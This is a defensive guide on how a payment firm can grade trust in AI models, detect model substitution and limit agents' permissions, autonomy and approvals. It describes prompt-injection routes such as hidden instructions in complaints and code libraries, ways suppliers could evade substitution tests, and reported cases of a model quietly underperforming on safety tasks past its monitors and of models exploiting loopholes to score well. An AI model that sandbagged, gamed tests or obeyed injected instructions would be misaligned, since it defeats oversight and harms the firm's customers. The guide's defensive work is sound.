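The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on what they publish about their main model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), applied 100 criteria to 13 companies. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

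Part of the fall may come from the method. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the criteria and added new companies. They also gathered the information themselves for six companies, and companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. But some companies disclosed less than before. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it no longer did so.

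The scores also describe models that newer ones have replaced. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 among the models scored. A high score means that a company publishes a lot, not that its model is safe.

For a buyer, the criteria are more useful than the totals. Several of them make good questions for a supplier:

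- Do you publish a log of changes to the model, and a policy for naming and retiring versions?
- Do you serve the full model or a quantized one? (Quantization stores the weights with less precision, which makes a model cheaper to run and can slightly change its answers.)
- Which outside organisations tested the model before its release?
- Do you disclose major security incidents that involve the model?
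- How much do your published tests overlap with the training data?

No company in the index answered the last question adequately. The payment firm can send the list to the suppliers of B and C and record "yes", "no" or "no answer" for each question. Each missing answer leaves the firm with more to test for itself.

Buyers who can't see how a developer built a model depend more on testing before they adopt it and on monitoring afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

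### Comparing a service with a known copy

A supplier could save money by serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises. If the model is open-weight, the buyer can download an authentic copy and compare the two. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, describe a way to do this that takes only one request to the service per question:

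1. Send an ordinary question to the service and keep its response.
2. Put the same question to the local copy many times, say 100, with the same settings. A model's responses vary, so this shows the range of what the authentic model writes.
3. Use the local copy to score all 101 responses by how expected their words are. For each token, the local copy ranks every possible next token by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the rank of the token that actually came next.
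4. Find where the service's response falls among the 100 local ones, from lowest score to highest.
5. Repeat this for many questions. If the service runs the same model, its responses are equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so about a tenth of them should land in each tenth of the range. A statistical test, the Cramér–von Mises test, measures how far the results are from this even spread.

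Zhu and colleagues tried the method on quantized models, models with hidden instructions that weaken their safeguards, models that had been trained further, and entirely different models. With the same number of requests, it detected these substitutions more reliably than two other tests.

The payment firm already has its own copy of Model A, so it could use this method if it rented extra capacity for A from a cloud company. It can't use the method on B or C because it has no authentic copy of either.

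### Fingerprinting a closed service

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, a way to test closed models. The method records how a model answers obscure factual questions through its official service. All models tend to know common facts, and none answers consistently about extremely obscure ones. The method relies on questions between these extremes, which one model answers the same way every time and other models often answer differently. A wrong answer identifies a model as well as a right one, as long as the model repeats it.

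The procedure has three stages:

1. **Record the fingerprint.** Ask the official service to propose obscure facts with numerical answers, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. Turn them into questions, ask each one several times with different wording and settings, and keep only those that get a consistent answer.
2. **Measure normal variation.** Ask the official service all the questions again and count how often it disagrees with its own recorded answers. From this count, calculate an upper limit for its true rate of disagreement, with 99% confidence.
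3. **Test the suspect service.** Ask it the same questions and count the disagreements. Raise an alarm if a service at the upper limit would produce that many less than 5% of the time.

Suppose the fingerprint has 300 questions and the official service disagrees with itself on 9 of them, or 3%. The upper limit then works out to about 6.2%, and the test raises an alarm at 27 disagreements, or 9%. A different model would usually disagree far more often. When Fang and colleagues compared four models, each model's answers differed from the recorded ones on 21% to 56% of another model's questions.

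They tested 16 commercial services from eight model families. A dishonest reseller might gain from substituting one service for another in 155 of the possible pairings, because the substitute was cheaper or in the same price class, and the test detected all 155. It raised no false alarms when they tested each of the 16 services against its own fingerprint, or in 28 further trials in September 2026, which included GPT-6 Astra. With only 44 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%.

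The method was less reliable when the substitute was in a higher price class than the advertised model. It missed 13 of 85 such swaps, and in all 13 the reference was a small, cheap model. Resellers have little reason to give customers a better model than they paid for, but a supplier might well upgrade its own service without notice, and the payment firm would want to know.

A swap is also harder to detect when the substitute handles only some of the requests. With two rounds of questions, the test detected a budget substitute 95% of the time once the substitute handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the models. A substitute of the same class as the model it replaced had to handle 22% to 55% of requests to be detected as often.

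Fang and colleagues then tested 28 services on six reseller platforms, and 7 failed. Six of the seven claimed to be Claude models, and two were close to the threshold. A failed test shows that a service answers differently from the official one, but not why. Still, cheaper services seemed more likely to fail. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 in both a low and a higher price tier, and the low tier failed on five of them and the higher tier on one.

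The tests are cheap. One test of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, and recording fingerprints for six flagship models cost $7.07 in total.

The payment firm rents B directly from its supplier, so it has no separate official service to compare with. It can instead record B's fingerprint on the day it approves B and repeat the test weekly. One or two false alarms in a year of weekly tests would not be surprising, so the firm should repeat a failed test before acting on it.

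This will catch a change of model, but it could miss a smaller change that matters to the firm. Fang and colleagues designed the method to ignore differences in instructions and settings, so that honest resellers would pass. If the supplier's retraining made B a more careless reviewer but didn't change its knowledge of chemistry, B might keep the same fingerprint. So the firm also needs to repeat its planted-fault trial.

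### How a supplier could defeat these tests

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a dishonest supplier might avoid detection. The supplier could serve a slightly cheaper version of the same model, or swap the model for only some requests. If it could recognise test questions, it could send those to the real model and everything else to the substitute. It could also stop providing information that some tests need, such as the probabilities of the model's words.

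Some tests failed to detect small changes to a model. Cai and colleagues trained software to distinguish the text output of four open-weight models from that of their quantized versions. It was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, although earlier researchers had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Asking the models to identify themselves didn't reveal quantization either, because they gave at most their family and developer. A hidden instruction could also make them claim to be something else.

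Fingerprinting makes cheating harder because the questions look ordinary and the buyer can generate new ones. But Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no guarantee against a supplier that recognises every test question. The payment firm should therefore send its questions through its usual account at irregular times, rather than in a batch at a fixed time each week.

If the firm records a fingerprint through the supplier's own service when the supplier is already serving a cheaper model, the fingerprint will be of the cheaper model, and every later test will pass.

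Hardware might eventually give stronger proof. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can produce signed evidence of the software it is running. Cai and colleagues consider it a promising way to prove which model answered a request, but it reduces performance and works only if the supplier adopts it.

Even perfect proof of which model a service runs would not show that the model was safe. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Astra had quietly underperformed on some safety research tasks and that the company's own monitors had mostly missed it (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*). A service that had run the same Astra since its release would have passed every test in this section.

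### Do open weights deserve more trust?

Supporters of open weights can point out that the payment firm's copy of A stays private and doesn't change, so last month's tests still apply, and that outside researchers can study the model's internals.

Even with a model's weights, nobody can yet work out everything it will do, so a fault that appears only in rare cases can stay hidden in an open model as easily as in a closed one. Such faults would be easier to look for if researchers knew the training data, but most developers of open-weight models don't publish it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the full information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. In the transparency index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential,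 averaged 30, which is below the average for all 13 companies.

Defenders of closed models argue that a large developer can test its model more thoroughly than a small customer could test an open one. The developer can employ specialists to attack the model, watch how millions of people use it, and put filters around it. A firm that runs its own model has to do this work itself. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring, attack testing and policy enforcement among the duties that move to the buyer. A payment firm with twenty engineers will do some of these jobs badly. But it can't check how well B's supplier does them, and the Astra case shows that a large developer's monitoring can fail too.

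*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports an evaluation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The evaluation included tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the agent reads. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

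CAISI tested the closed models as sold to the public, with the developers' filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so the comparison reflects more than whether the weights are open or closed. It warned that Z.ai's service might give different results. A buyer of a closed model gets the filters as part of the service, while a buyer who downloads GLM-5.2 has to add its own. Anyone who runs the weights can also remove the model's trained refusals, so the firm would have to protect its copy from tampering.

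Safeguards also vary with the kind of request. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused when CAISI gave it tools and the task of developing an attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, didn't prevent such work either. The preliminary evaluation covered only cyber tasks, so a firm choosing a model to review refund code can learn little from it about how many faults Kimi K3 would miss.

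iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises a broader comparison by Gray Swan, an AI safety company. Within 15 attacks using hidden instructions, Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon gave way 2.3% of the time, and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Open models generally did worse. But closed models varied widely in how often they cheated by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

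On this evidence, closed models from the leading developers currently resist hijacking better than open models, but models within each group differ too much for the firm to grade a model by whether it is open or closed. The firm should grade a specific version of a model together with the machines it runs on and the safeguards used with it.

### Setting a trust level

The payment firm uses three trust levels. The requirements and time limits below are a suggestion, and another firm might reasonably choose stricter ones.

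| Level | Evidence required | Valid for |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None: every new model starts here | No limit |
| Medium | A system card for the exact version, passed tests in the model's role, and a way to detect changes | 6 months |
| High | All of the above, plus an outside evaluation of the same version with the same safeguards, a year's record with the supplier or developer, and someone with a duty to report faults | 3 months |

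A high grade expires sooner than a low one because the firm will rely on it for more. The duty to report faults can belong to the supplier, under a contract, or to a named employee who follows news about an open-weight model.

To grade a model, the firm goes through these steps:

1. **Define what it is grading.** The firm writes down the version, who runs it, whether it is quantized, and which filters surround it. "A on our machines" and "A from a cloud company" get separate grades.
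2. **Collect the documents and list the gaps.** A missing outside evaluation goes on the list as missing, even if everyone at the firm assumes that one exists.
3. **Run its own tests.** These include planted faults, and also hidden instructions in complaints and code comments, because the agents read both. If a model obeyed 1% of such instructions, it would pass 300 independent tests without a failure only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). The tests should resemble real work as closely as possible, since models may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation.
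4. **Have someone independent decide.** The head of security sets the grade, because the engineers who want to use C have a reason to be generous. A high grade also needs the agreement of the person responsible for customers' data.
5. **Set an end date.** If nobody renews the grade by then, the model drops one level.

Some events lower the grade before that date. The firm can let software lower a grade, but only a person can raise it again.

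- **The model drops to low** if its version changes, if it fails two fingerprint tests in a row, or if it takes a serious action that nobody can explain. For A, a version change includes further training, quantization and new software for running the model.
- **The model drops one level** if someone publishes a successful attack on it, if its supplier reports a relevant incident, or if the supplier changes owner or rewrites its terms. It stays there until the head of security has decided whether the event affects the firm.

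After a reported incident, the firm can restore the supplier's grade once the supplier has explained the fault and the firm has tested for it. Permanently lowering the grade for every reported incident would favour suppliers that report nothing.

### The grades of A, B and C

Suppose the firm has collected the following evidence.

**Model B is rated high.** Its supplier publishes a system card and a change log, and a government institute has tested the same version with the same filters. The contract names the version and requires the supplier to give 30 days' notice of changes and to report incidents. The firm has used this supplier for two years, B has passed its tests as planner and reviewer, and its fingerprint hasn't changed. The firm still can't see B's weights, training data or full reasoning. A high rating means that B has met the firm's strictest requirements, but it could still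 have a fault that nobody has found.

Model C gets a low grade. It writes the best code of the three, but that doesn't show how it would respond to a hidden instruction. The system card gives scores without explaining the tests, no outside organisation has evaluated C, and the contract lets the supplier change it without notice. The firm could raise C to medium fairly soon if the supplier provides a fuller system card and C passes the hidden-instruction tests. A high grade will require at least a year's record with the supplier.

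**Model A is medium.** The firm's copy can't change without the firm knowing, and A has passed the firm's tests as tester and release agent. Its developer has published a system card. An outside institute has evaluated the full version of A, but the firm runs a quantized one to save money. No one at the firm is responsible for following reports of faults in A. The firm could fix both problems by paying an evaluator to test its own copy and assigning an engineer to follow the reports.

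If the firm had given extra credit for open weights, A might have ranked above B despite having less evidence behind it than B. Extra credit for a supplier's service might have made C rank equal to A.

A new version of B starts at low, the same grade as C, whatever grade the old version had. That would leave the firm without a highly trusted planner or reviewer. With 30 days' notice from the supplier, the firm can test the new version while the old one is still running, but it may have to wait longer for an outside evaluation.

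## Limiting what a less trusted model may do

The payment firm gave Model C a low trust level but still wants to use it for coding, so the firm needs limits that hold even if C behaves badly. This could happen through no fault of C's supplier, because C might follow an instruction hidden in a code comment or an outside library, an attack known as prompt injection.

### Assuming that an attacker controls the model

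Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, propose a strict standard. A system is well governed, they argue, only if an agent whose output an attacker fully controls still can't exceed the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it. They consider four attacks:

| Attack | How it works | Example at the payment firm |
|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | The attacker gets an agent to misuse access that it rightly has | A complaint with hidden instructions makes the planner look up another shop's records |
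| Token theft | The attacker copies a credential and uses it elsewhere | A key from the coder's machine opens the code store from the attacker's laptop |
| Privilege escalation | Hidden instructions make an agent seek access beyond its task | The coder calls the release tool |
| Compromised sub-agent | The attacker controls a sub-agent that has more access than it needs | The coder holds the planner's key to the complaints database |

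Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements from these attacks:

1. Every permission traces back to a person who granted it.
2. Each handover from one agent to another can only narrow the permissions.
3. A credential works only for the program that received it.
4. Credentials expire quickly.
5. Keys change automatically.
6. When someone withdraws a permission, every tool soon stops accepting it.
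7. A log links each action to the agents and the person behind it, and shows any tampering.
8. Software outside the model makes every access decision.

The last requirement matters most because if the model's output determines what the model may do, an attacker who controls the model also controls its permissions. The same applies to Model B. Its high trust level is a reason to give it more access, but its output should never determine how much.

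Dantuluri and Sundi checked the eight requirements against three popular agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. By default, the three frameworks met none of the requirements. MCP fully met the fourth, partly met five others, and missed the second and seventh.

The testing behind these results was limited. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the model, and judged the other frameworks by reading their code or specification. They also scored MCP twice, and the scores differ on three of the eight requirements. None of the frameworks claims to be an authorization system, so the finding is essentially that builders have to add one. Both researchers work at VotalAI, which sells a product for this purpose, so they have an interest in finding a gap. They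 do cite independent evidence, including a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which over 40% offered tools without checking who was calling.

They then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated handovers, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions with a shared key, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The size of that gap depends on the invented environment, and no live model took part. The design should still carry over to real systems, because what a sub-agent can reach depends on its task, however large the system becomes.

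The broker can't prevent harm within the task. An attacker who controls C can still write a bad refund calculation, because editing that calculation is C's job. The firm needs its reviewer and tester to catch it.

### One tool call from request to log

Suppose C is fixing the yen refunds and has to change the file that calculates refund amounts. The call goes through five steps:

1. **The model proposes an action.** C's supplier returns a tool call that names the editing tool, the file and the new lines.
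2. **A rule outside the model checks the call.** It covers identity (does the call come from the coder's program, and which model produced it?), task (is the yen task open and assigned to the coder?), tool (is editing on the coder's list?) and arguments (is the file part of the refund code in the coder's own copy?). If any answer is no or missing, the software refuses.
3. **The firm's software issues a short-lived credential.** It allows one edit to that file, expires after 60 seconds and works only for the coder's program. C never sees it.
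4. **The tool acts.** It checks the credential and changes the file.
5. **The software logs the result.** The entry gives the task, agent, model, arguments, decision and outcome.

Builders can easily leave out the check on arguments. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions are authorized. A coder with a general key to the code store could edit the refund calculation, but also the file that lists its own permissions.

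The firm issues a credential for each call. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker issues one for each handover and checks it at every call, which is simpler and a little less strict. The check adds very little delay, since the broker took about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision and a model usually takes at least a few tenths of a second to respond.

The path protects the firm only if the coder cannot bypass it. If the coder can run any command in a terminal, it can change a file without using the editing tool. The firm therefore runs the coder's commands in a sandbox, a closed environment that contains only the coder's copy of the files and has no network connection.

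The agents must not be able to change the log either. The firm can make tampering visible by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, it will no longer match the code in the next one. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and found that few reported any such protection.

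### Narrowing permissions at each handover

When one agent gives work to another, the second agent's permissions should be the intersection of the first agent's permissions and its own limits. In other words, it may do only what both allow. For the yen task, this gives:

| Action | Planner's permissions for this request | Coder's own limits | Coder's permissions for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read shops' complaints | Yes | No | No |
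| Edit a copy of the refund code | Yes, by assigning it | Yes | Yes |
| Edit a copy of the login code | No | Yes | No |
| Release software | No | No | No |

The planner has no editing tool, only the right to have the refund code edited, which it can pass on to the coder. Without that right, the intersection of their permissions would leave the coder with nothing it may edit.

The simplest mistake is to give the coder the planner's key, which lets C read every complaint, including shoppers' names and payment details.

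A less obvious failure can occur even when each agent has the correct key. Suppose an outside library contains a hidden instruction to collect shoppers' payment details. C can't open the complaints database, so it tells the planner, "To reproduce the fault, I need the last 50 complaints in full." The planner runs on B, which the firm trusts, and has access to the database. The request looks reasonable, so B returns the complaints. C has now read the data through B, and C's supplier has a copy.

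To prevent this, every request has to list the agents behind it. When the planner opens the database to answer the coder, the database software receives "planner, for coder on C" and allows only what both agents are permitted to do. The coder isn't permitted to read complaints, so the software blocks the request. The planner can still read them for its own work. If it copies a complaint into its reply to the coder, a filter on messages to C has to remove the personal details.

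### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent does before needing approval from a person or a fixed rule. It is separate from permissions, which determine what the agent can reach. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What this could mean for the coder |
|---|---|---|
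| 1 | Operator | A programmer does the work and asks the coder for suggestions |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two share the work, and the programmer can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The coder leads and asks the programmer how to treat unusual currencies |
| 4 | Approver | The coder works alone and stops only when it is stuck or needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The programmer can read the log and switch the coder off, but nothing else |

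Feng and colleagues treat the autonomy level as the developer's choice, whatever the model's abilities. A very capable model can work at level 1, and a weak one can work at level 5 on a simple task. In their example, an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy, even though it can do little. An agent that has many tools but asks before using them can do more, with less autonomy.

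Approval also doesn't make an action easier to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, whoever authorizes it. If a person approves a mistaken refund, the money is still gone once it has been sent. The firm can hold large refunds for an hour before sending them so someone can cancel.

In Feng and colleagues' definition, the user can be another agent. The payment firm's coder gets its tasks from the planner, so "level 4" could mean that one model approves another's actions with no person involved. The firm should record which person or model gives each approval.

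Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's autonomy level by experiment. The evaluator first has the agent attempt a set of tasks without help. If the agent falls short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it reaches that rate. This measures how much help the agent needs to finish its work, but not how much supervision it needs to be safe, since an agent can finish every task without help and still obey a hidden instruction in the next one.

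*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones. The payment firm lets C work at level 4 inside the sandbox, where mistakes do little harm, and gives it no permissions outside. Feng and colleagues accept even level 5 if the developer is careful and the environment keeps the agent's actions from affecting the outside world.

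### Limits that software can enforce

A level of autonomy is too general for software to enforce, so the firm turns it into specific limits:

- **Tools.** Each agent has a short list of tools, and a tool missing from the list doesn't work. A narrow tool such as "run the refund tests" is safer than a general one such as "run any command".
- **Data.** The firm removes what the agent doesn't need before the request leaves its machines. No later rule can recall data from a supplier.
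- **Spending.** One budget covers the whole task, including any sub-agents. The limit applies to the firm's money as well as to model use, if an agent can buy anything.
- **Run time.** The software stops an agent after a set time or number of tool calls. This catches agents that repeat a failing step all night.
- **Sub-agents.** The firm limits both how many an agent can start and how many levels deep they go. If each agent can start five others, three levels produce 155 sub-agents (5 + 25 + 125). With a separate $20 budget for each, one task could cost $3,100.
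- **Irreversible actions.** Deleting records, sending money and releasing software need approval. Where it can, the firm replaces them with actions that it can undo, such as moving a file to an archive.

These limits follow a principle from OWASP, which publishes security guidance for software developers. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes "least agency" as giving agents the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Least agency extends least privilege, which limits what an agent can access, by also limiting how freely the agent may use that access. If the tester has permission to delete old test data, least privilege confines it to the test database, and least agency may also require it to get approval before deleting anything.

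Least agency is a principle in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which lists ten risks, including misuse of legitimate tools, leaked credentials, compromised components from outside suppliers and false messages between agents. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, OWASP recommends countering tool misuse with least agency, least privilege for tools, approval of individual actions, sandboxes and controls on outgoing connections.

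Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a simple test. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes input that someone untrustworthy may have written;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect private data and send it away. If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision, such as a person's approval.

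The payment firm's planner reads complaints from outside, and some contain shoppers' details, so it already has the first two properties. If the firm also let the planner email shops, a person would have to approve each email. The coder reads outside libraries and private source code, so the firm keeps it from having the third property by blocking its network access and holding its changes in a copy until they pass review and testing.

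A chain of agents can break the rule even if each agent obeys it. For example, a release agent may read only messages from colleagues, but if the planner copies text from a complaint into one of those messages, the release agent is processing an outsider's input. The firm should track where text came from as it moves between agents. Meta describes a similar design for an internal coding agent, which filters its input by author.

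The rule also doesn't address the supplier, which still receives source code with every request. It doesn't cover ordinary mistakes or excessive permissions either. Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

### When a valid approval is false

The firm's release tool accepts a change only if the reviewer and the tester have both signed it. A digital signature proves which program approved the change, and the tool can check the signature without relying on any model's judgement.

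*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied what such checks can achieve, using simulated tasks similar to paying a $100 expense claim. A model saw a message saying the expense had been approved, but not the official record showing whether it had been. It could request the payment, take a safer step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing.

In one experiment with 48 tasks, the authorization behind some requests was invalid. Llama 4 Maverick requested the action anyway in 54.2% of those trials and Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The tool carried out none of these requests because it was designed to reject every invalid authorization, and one could succeed only by bypassing that check. The main finding is that some models request actions with invalid authorization much more often than others,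 but a firm doesn't need to know which ones if the tool checks every request.

Zhu and colleagues gave the model the true record after each of 257 refusals, and it chose a safe next step every time. The payment firm's refusals should therefore include the reason and the current facts, so that an honest agent can continue.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the approved claim is true. An attacker who controls the tester can have it sign "all tests passed" when none did, and the release tool will still find the signature valid. Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut as the smallest number of signers an attacker must control to get a false claim approved. It is one if a single signature is enough, and two if the rule requires any two of three signers. In a test with Llama on 80 tasks, no false claim got through when the attacker controlled too few signers, and every one did when it controlled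 enough. Llama was the only model that had passed the entry checks, which included checks on behavior, so the test illustrates the mechanism but provides little evidence about models in general.

The payment firm requires two signatures, so its authority cut is two, but only if the signers are independent. If one program held both keys, the cut would be one. Using the same model as reviewer and tester would also weaken the protection, because a hidden instruction that works on one would probably work on the other. The firm uses model B as reviewer and model A as tester to avoid shared mistakes, which also makes an attack harder.

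Requiring more signatures can also stop legitimate work. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude carried out only 0.8% of the justified actions.

A better defence is to check the claim directly where possible. The release tool can fetch the test results from the machine that ran the tests, so it doesn't have to rely on the tester's message. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining signatures with such independent checks, though they didn't test the combination.

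### Permissions that follow an agent's record

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, object that the fixed permissions described so far stay in place when an agent becomes less trustworthy, for instance after it has read a malicious document. They propose dividing a score for current trust by a score for the action's risk. If the result is high, the agent acts alone; if it is middling, a person decides; if it is low, the software blocks the action. Suppose the trust score is 0.6 and the two thresholds are 2 and 1. The agent may run a test with risk 0.2 (a result of 3), needs approval to edit refund code with risk 0.5 (1.2), and can't release software with risk 0.9 (0.67). These numbers are invented, and someone at a real firm would also have to choose the scores and thresholds.

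Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, calculate trust from an agent's record. If r is the share of checks that the agent passes and w is the weight of a failure relative to a success, trust settles at:

T = r / (r + w(1 − r))

Suppose C passes 90 of every 100 checks and a failure counts three times as much as a success. The 10 failures then count as 30, and trust is 90 / (90 + 30) = 0.75. If C passes only 30 of every 100, trust falls to about 0.13. Recent results count more than old ones. In the simulation by Nipu and colleagues, each new check reduced the weight of all earlier ones by 1.5%, so a result lost half its weight after about 46 checks.

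They calculate this separately for five aspects of an agent, including whether its claims are reliable, whether it behaves cooperatively and whether it keeps to its role. A low score for reliable claims also lowers the other scores. The software recalculates the scores at every step and withdraws a permission if the combined score, or any score that the permission requires, falls below its threshold.

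This is meant to stop a sleeper agent, which behaves well until it has gained access. In the simulation, the reliability of one agent's claims dropped from about 90% to 30% at step 80, while the agent remained equally cooperative. Over 400 runs, the agent lost its high-risk permission an average of 3.1 steps after the drop. A rule based on cooperation alone would never have withdrawn that permission.

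Only mathematical proofs and that simulation support this method, and nobody has shown that it works in a deployed system. The proofs assume that some check detects when an agent becomes unreliable, which is the hard part in practice. An attacker who controls C could pass every check until making the one harmful change.

The speed of the withdrawal is also somewhat suspect. The simulation's settings imply that three failures in a row lower a trust score only from 0.75 to about 0.67, which is still well above the threshold of 0.55. The combined score was therefore probably close to the threshold before anything went wrong, and an honest agent with a score that close could lose its permission through a little bad luck.

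The payment firm can still use the formula to remove permissions. If C's score falls below 0.6, the software suspends C's editing permission. With a failure weight of 3, a score below 0.6 means C passed fewer than about 82% of checks. As with trust levels, only a person can restore or add permissions.

### Does each new supplier make the firm less safe?

Each additional supplier gives another company access to the firm's data and adds another model that an attacker might compromise. If each supplier had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of a serious breach in a year, and breaches were independent, using two suppliers instead of one would raise the chance of at least one breach to about 4%. Permissions can't remove this risk, because a supplier needs to receive the code that its model works on.

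Dividing the work between B and C, with the limits above, can reduce how much each breach exposes. If B did everything, a breach at its supplier could expose both complaints and source code. If C does the coding, a breach at C's supplier exposes only the parts of the code that C has worked on, and no complaints. But B still sees that code when it reviews the changes, so adding C gives a second company a copy without reducing what B's supplier holds.

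Using different models makes an attack easier if the attacker needs only one of them to comply, and harder if the attacker needs them all. Suppose a hidden instruction has a 10% chance of working on each model, independently. If each of three models can issue refunds alone, the chance that at least one follows the instruction is 27%. If all three have to agree, the chance that the attack works is 0.1%. With copies of a single model, the chance could be close to 10% in both cases. A firm that adds suppliers should therefore keep dangerous permissions away from most of its agents and require several different models to agree before any irreversible action.

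The objection is strongest when a new supplier brings only a small improvement. If C wrote only slightly better code than B, the firm would do better to leave C out and use B as coder, with A or a person as reviewer.

### Approvals that nobody reads

People asked to approve too many requests stop reading them. Feng and colleagues warn of this "meaningless rubber stamping" at level 4 and say a misaligned agent could exploit it by gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. They leave the remedy as an open question. Meta says its own rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. One of the ten risks Sotiropoulos and colleagues list is that confident, polished explanations can mislead people into approving harmful actions.

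The number of approval requests alone can make careful reading impossible. If the coder makes 40 tool calls per task and the firm handles 20 tasks a day, someone must approve 800 calls a day. At 30 seconds each, that takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. Someone who has clicked "approve" 700 times is unlikely to notice that the next request is different.

The firm can drop most of these approvals without losing much. Software can settle any question with a definite answer, such as whether a file belongs to the task. Edits inside the sandbox need no approval, because the firm can throw the copy away. That leaves perhaps five decisions a day, such as adding an outside library or changing a payment limit, and a person can spend ten minutes on each.

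The approver should see the action, with the exact lines or the amount of money, before the agent's explanation. The firm can also test its approvers occasionally with harmful requests that the software won't carry out. If they approve several of these, the approval step isn't protecting anything, and the firm should replace it with a fixed rule or remove the permission.

### Model C's permissions as coder

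The firm writes C's permissions as a list that software can enforce. The numbers are invented, and a firm with larger tasks would choose higher ones.

| Subject | Coder on C |
|---|---|
| Reading | Code and tests that the task needs, in a fresh copy for each task |
| Editing | Only the code that the task covers |
| Protected files | No changes to the tests, the rule that refuses refunds larger than the payment, the release settings or this list |
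| Commands | Build and test commands inside the sandbox |
| Customer data | None; tests use invented shops and payments |
| Passwords and keys | None |
| Network | None from the sandbox; only the gateway contacts C's supplier |
| Outside libraries | A person approves each one, and the firm's software installs it |
| Messages | Questions to the planner and replies to the reviewer, both under the coder's permissions |
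| Spending | $10 per task and $150 per day |
| Run time | 2 hours and 200 tool calls per task |
| Sub-agents | None |
| Finished work | C can submit a change, but B has to approve it and A's tests have to pass before release |
| Expiry | At the end of each task, or at once if C's version changes |

For the yen refunds, C can read the refund code, correct the calculation and run the tests without asking anyone. C can't change a test that expects the wrong amount, but it can explain the problem to the reviewer, and the tester can correct the test. If C requests a currency library, the task waits for a person.

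If the firm later raises C to a medium trust level, it might let C run longer or start a sub-agent with its own narrower list. It still wouldn't give C customer data or the release tool, because a coder needs neither, whichever model it runs on.

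## Monitoring agents that run on outside models

Model C has permission to edit the refund code, and that permission allows edits that break refunds as well as edits that fix them. To find out what C does with its access, the firm needs monitors. A monitor is a program, model or person that examines an agent's actions and can raise an alarm or block an action.

### What the firm can record

Every request to C leaves through the firm's gateway, and every response comes back through it. The firm can therefore record a good deal about a closed model without any help from the supplier:

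| Record | Where it comes from | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and responses | The gateway | A hidden instruction in a code comment that C received |
| Tool calls and results | The software that runs the tools | An attempt to open a protected file |
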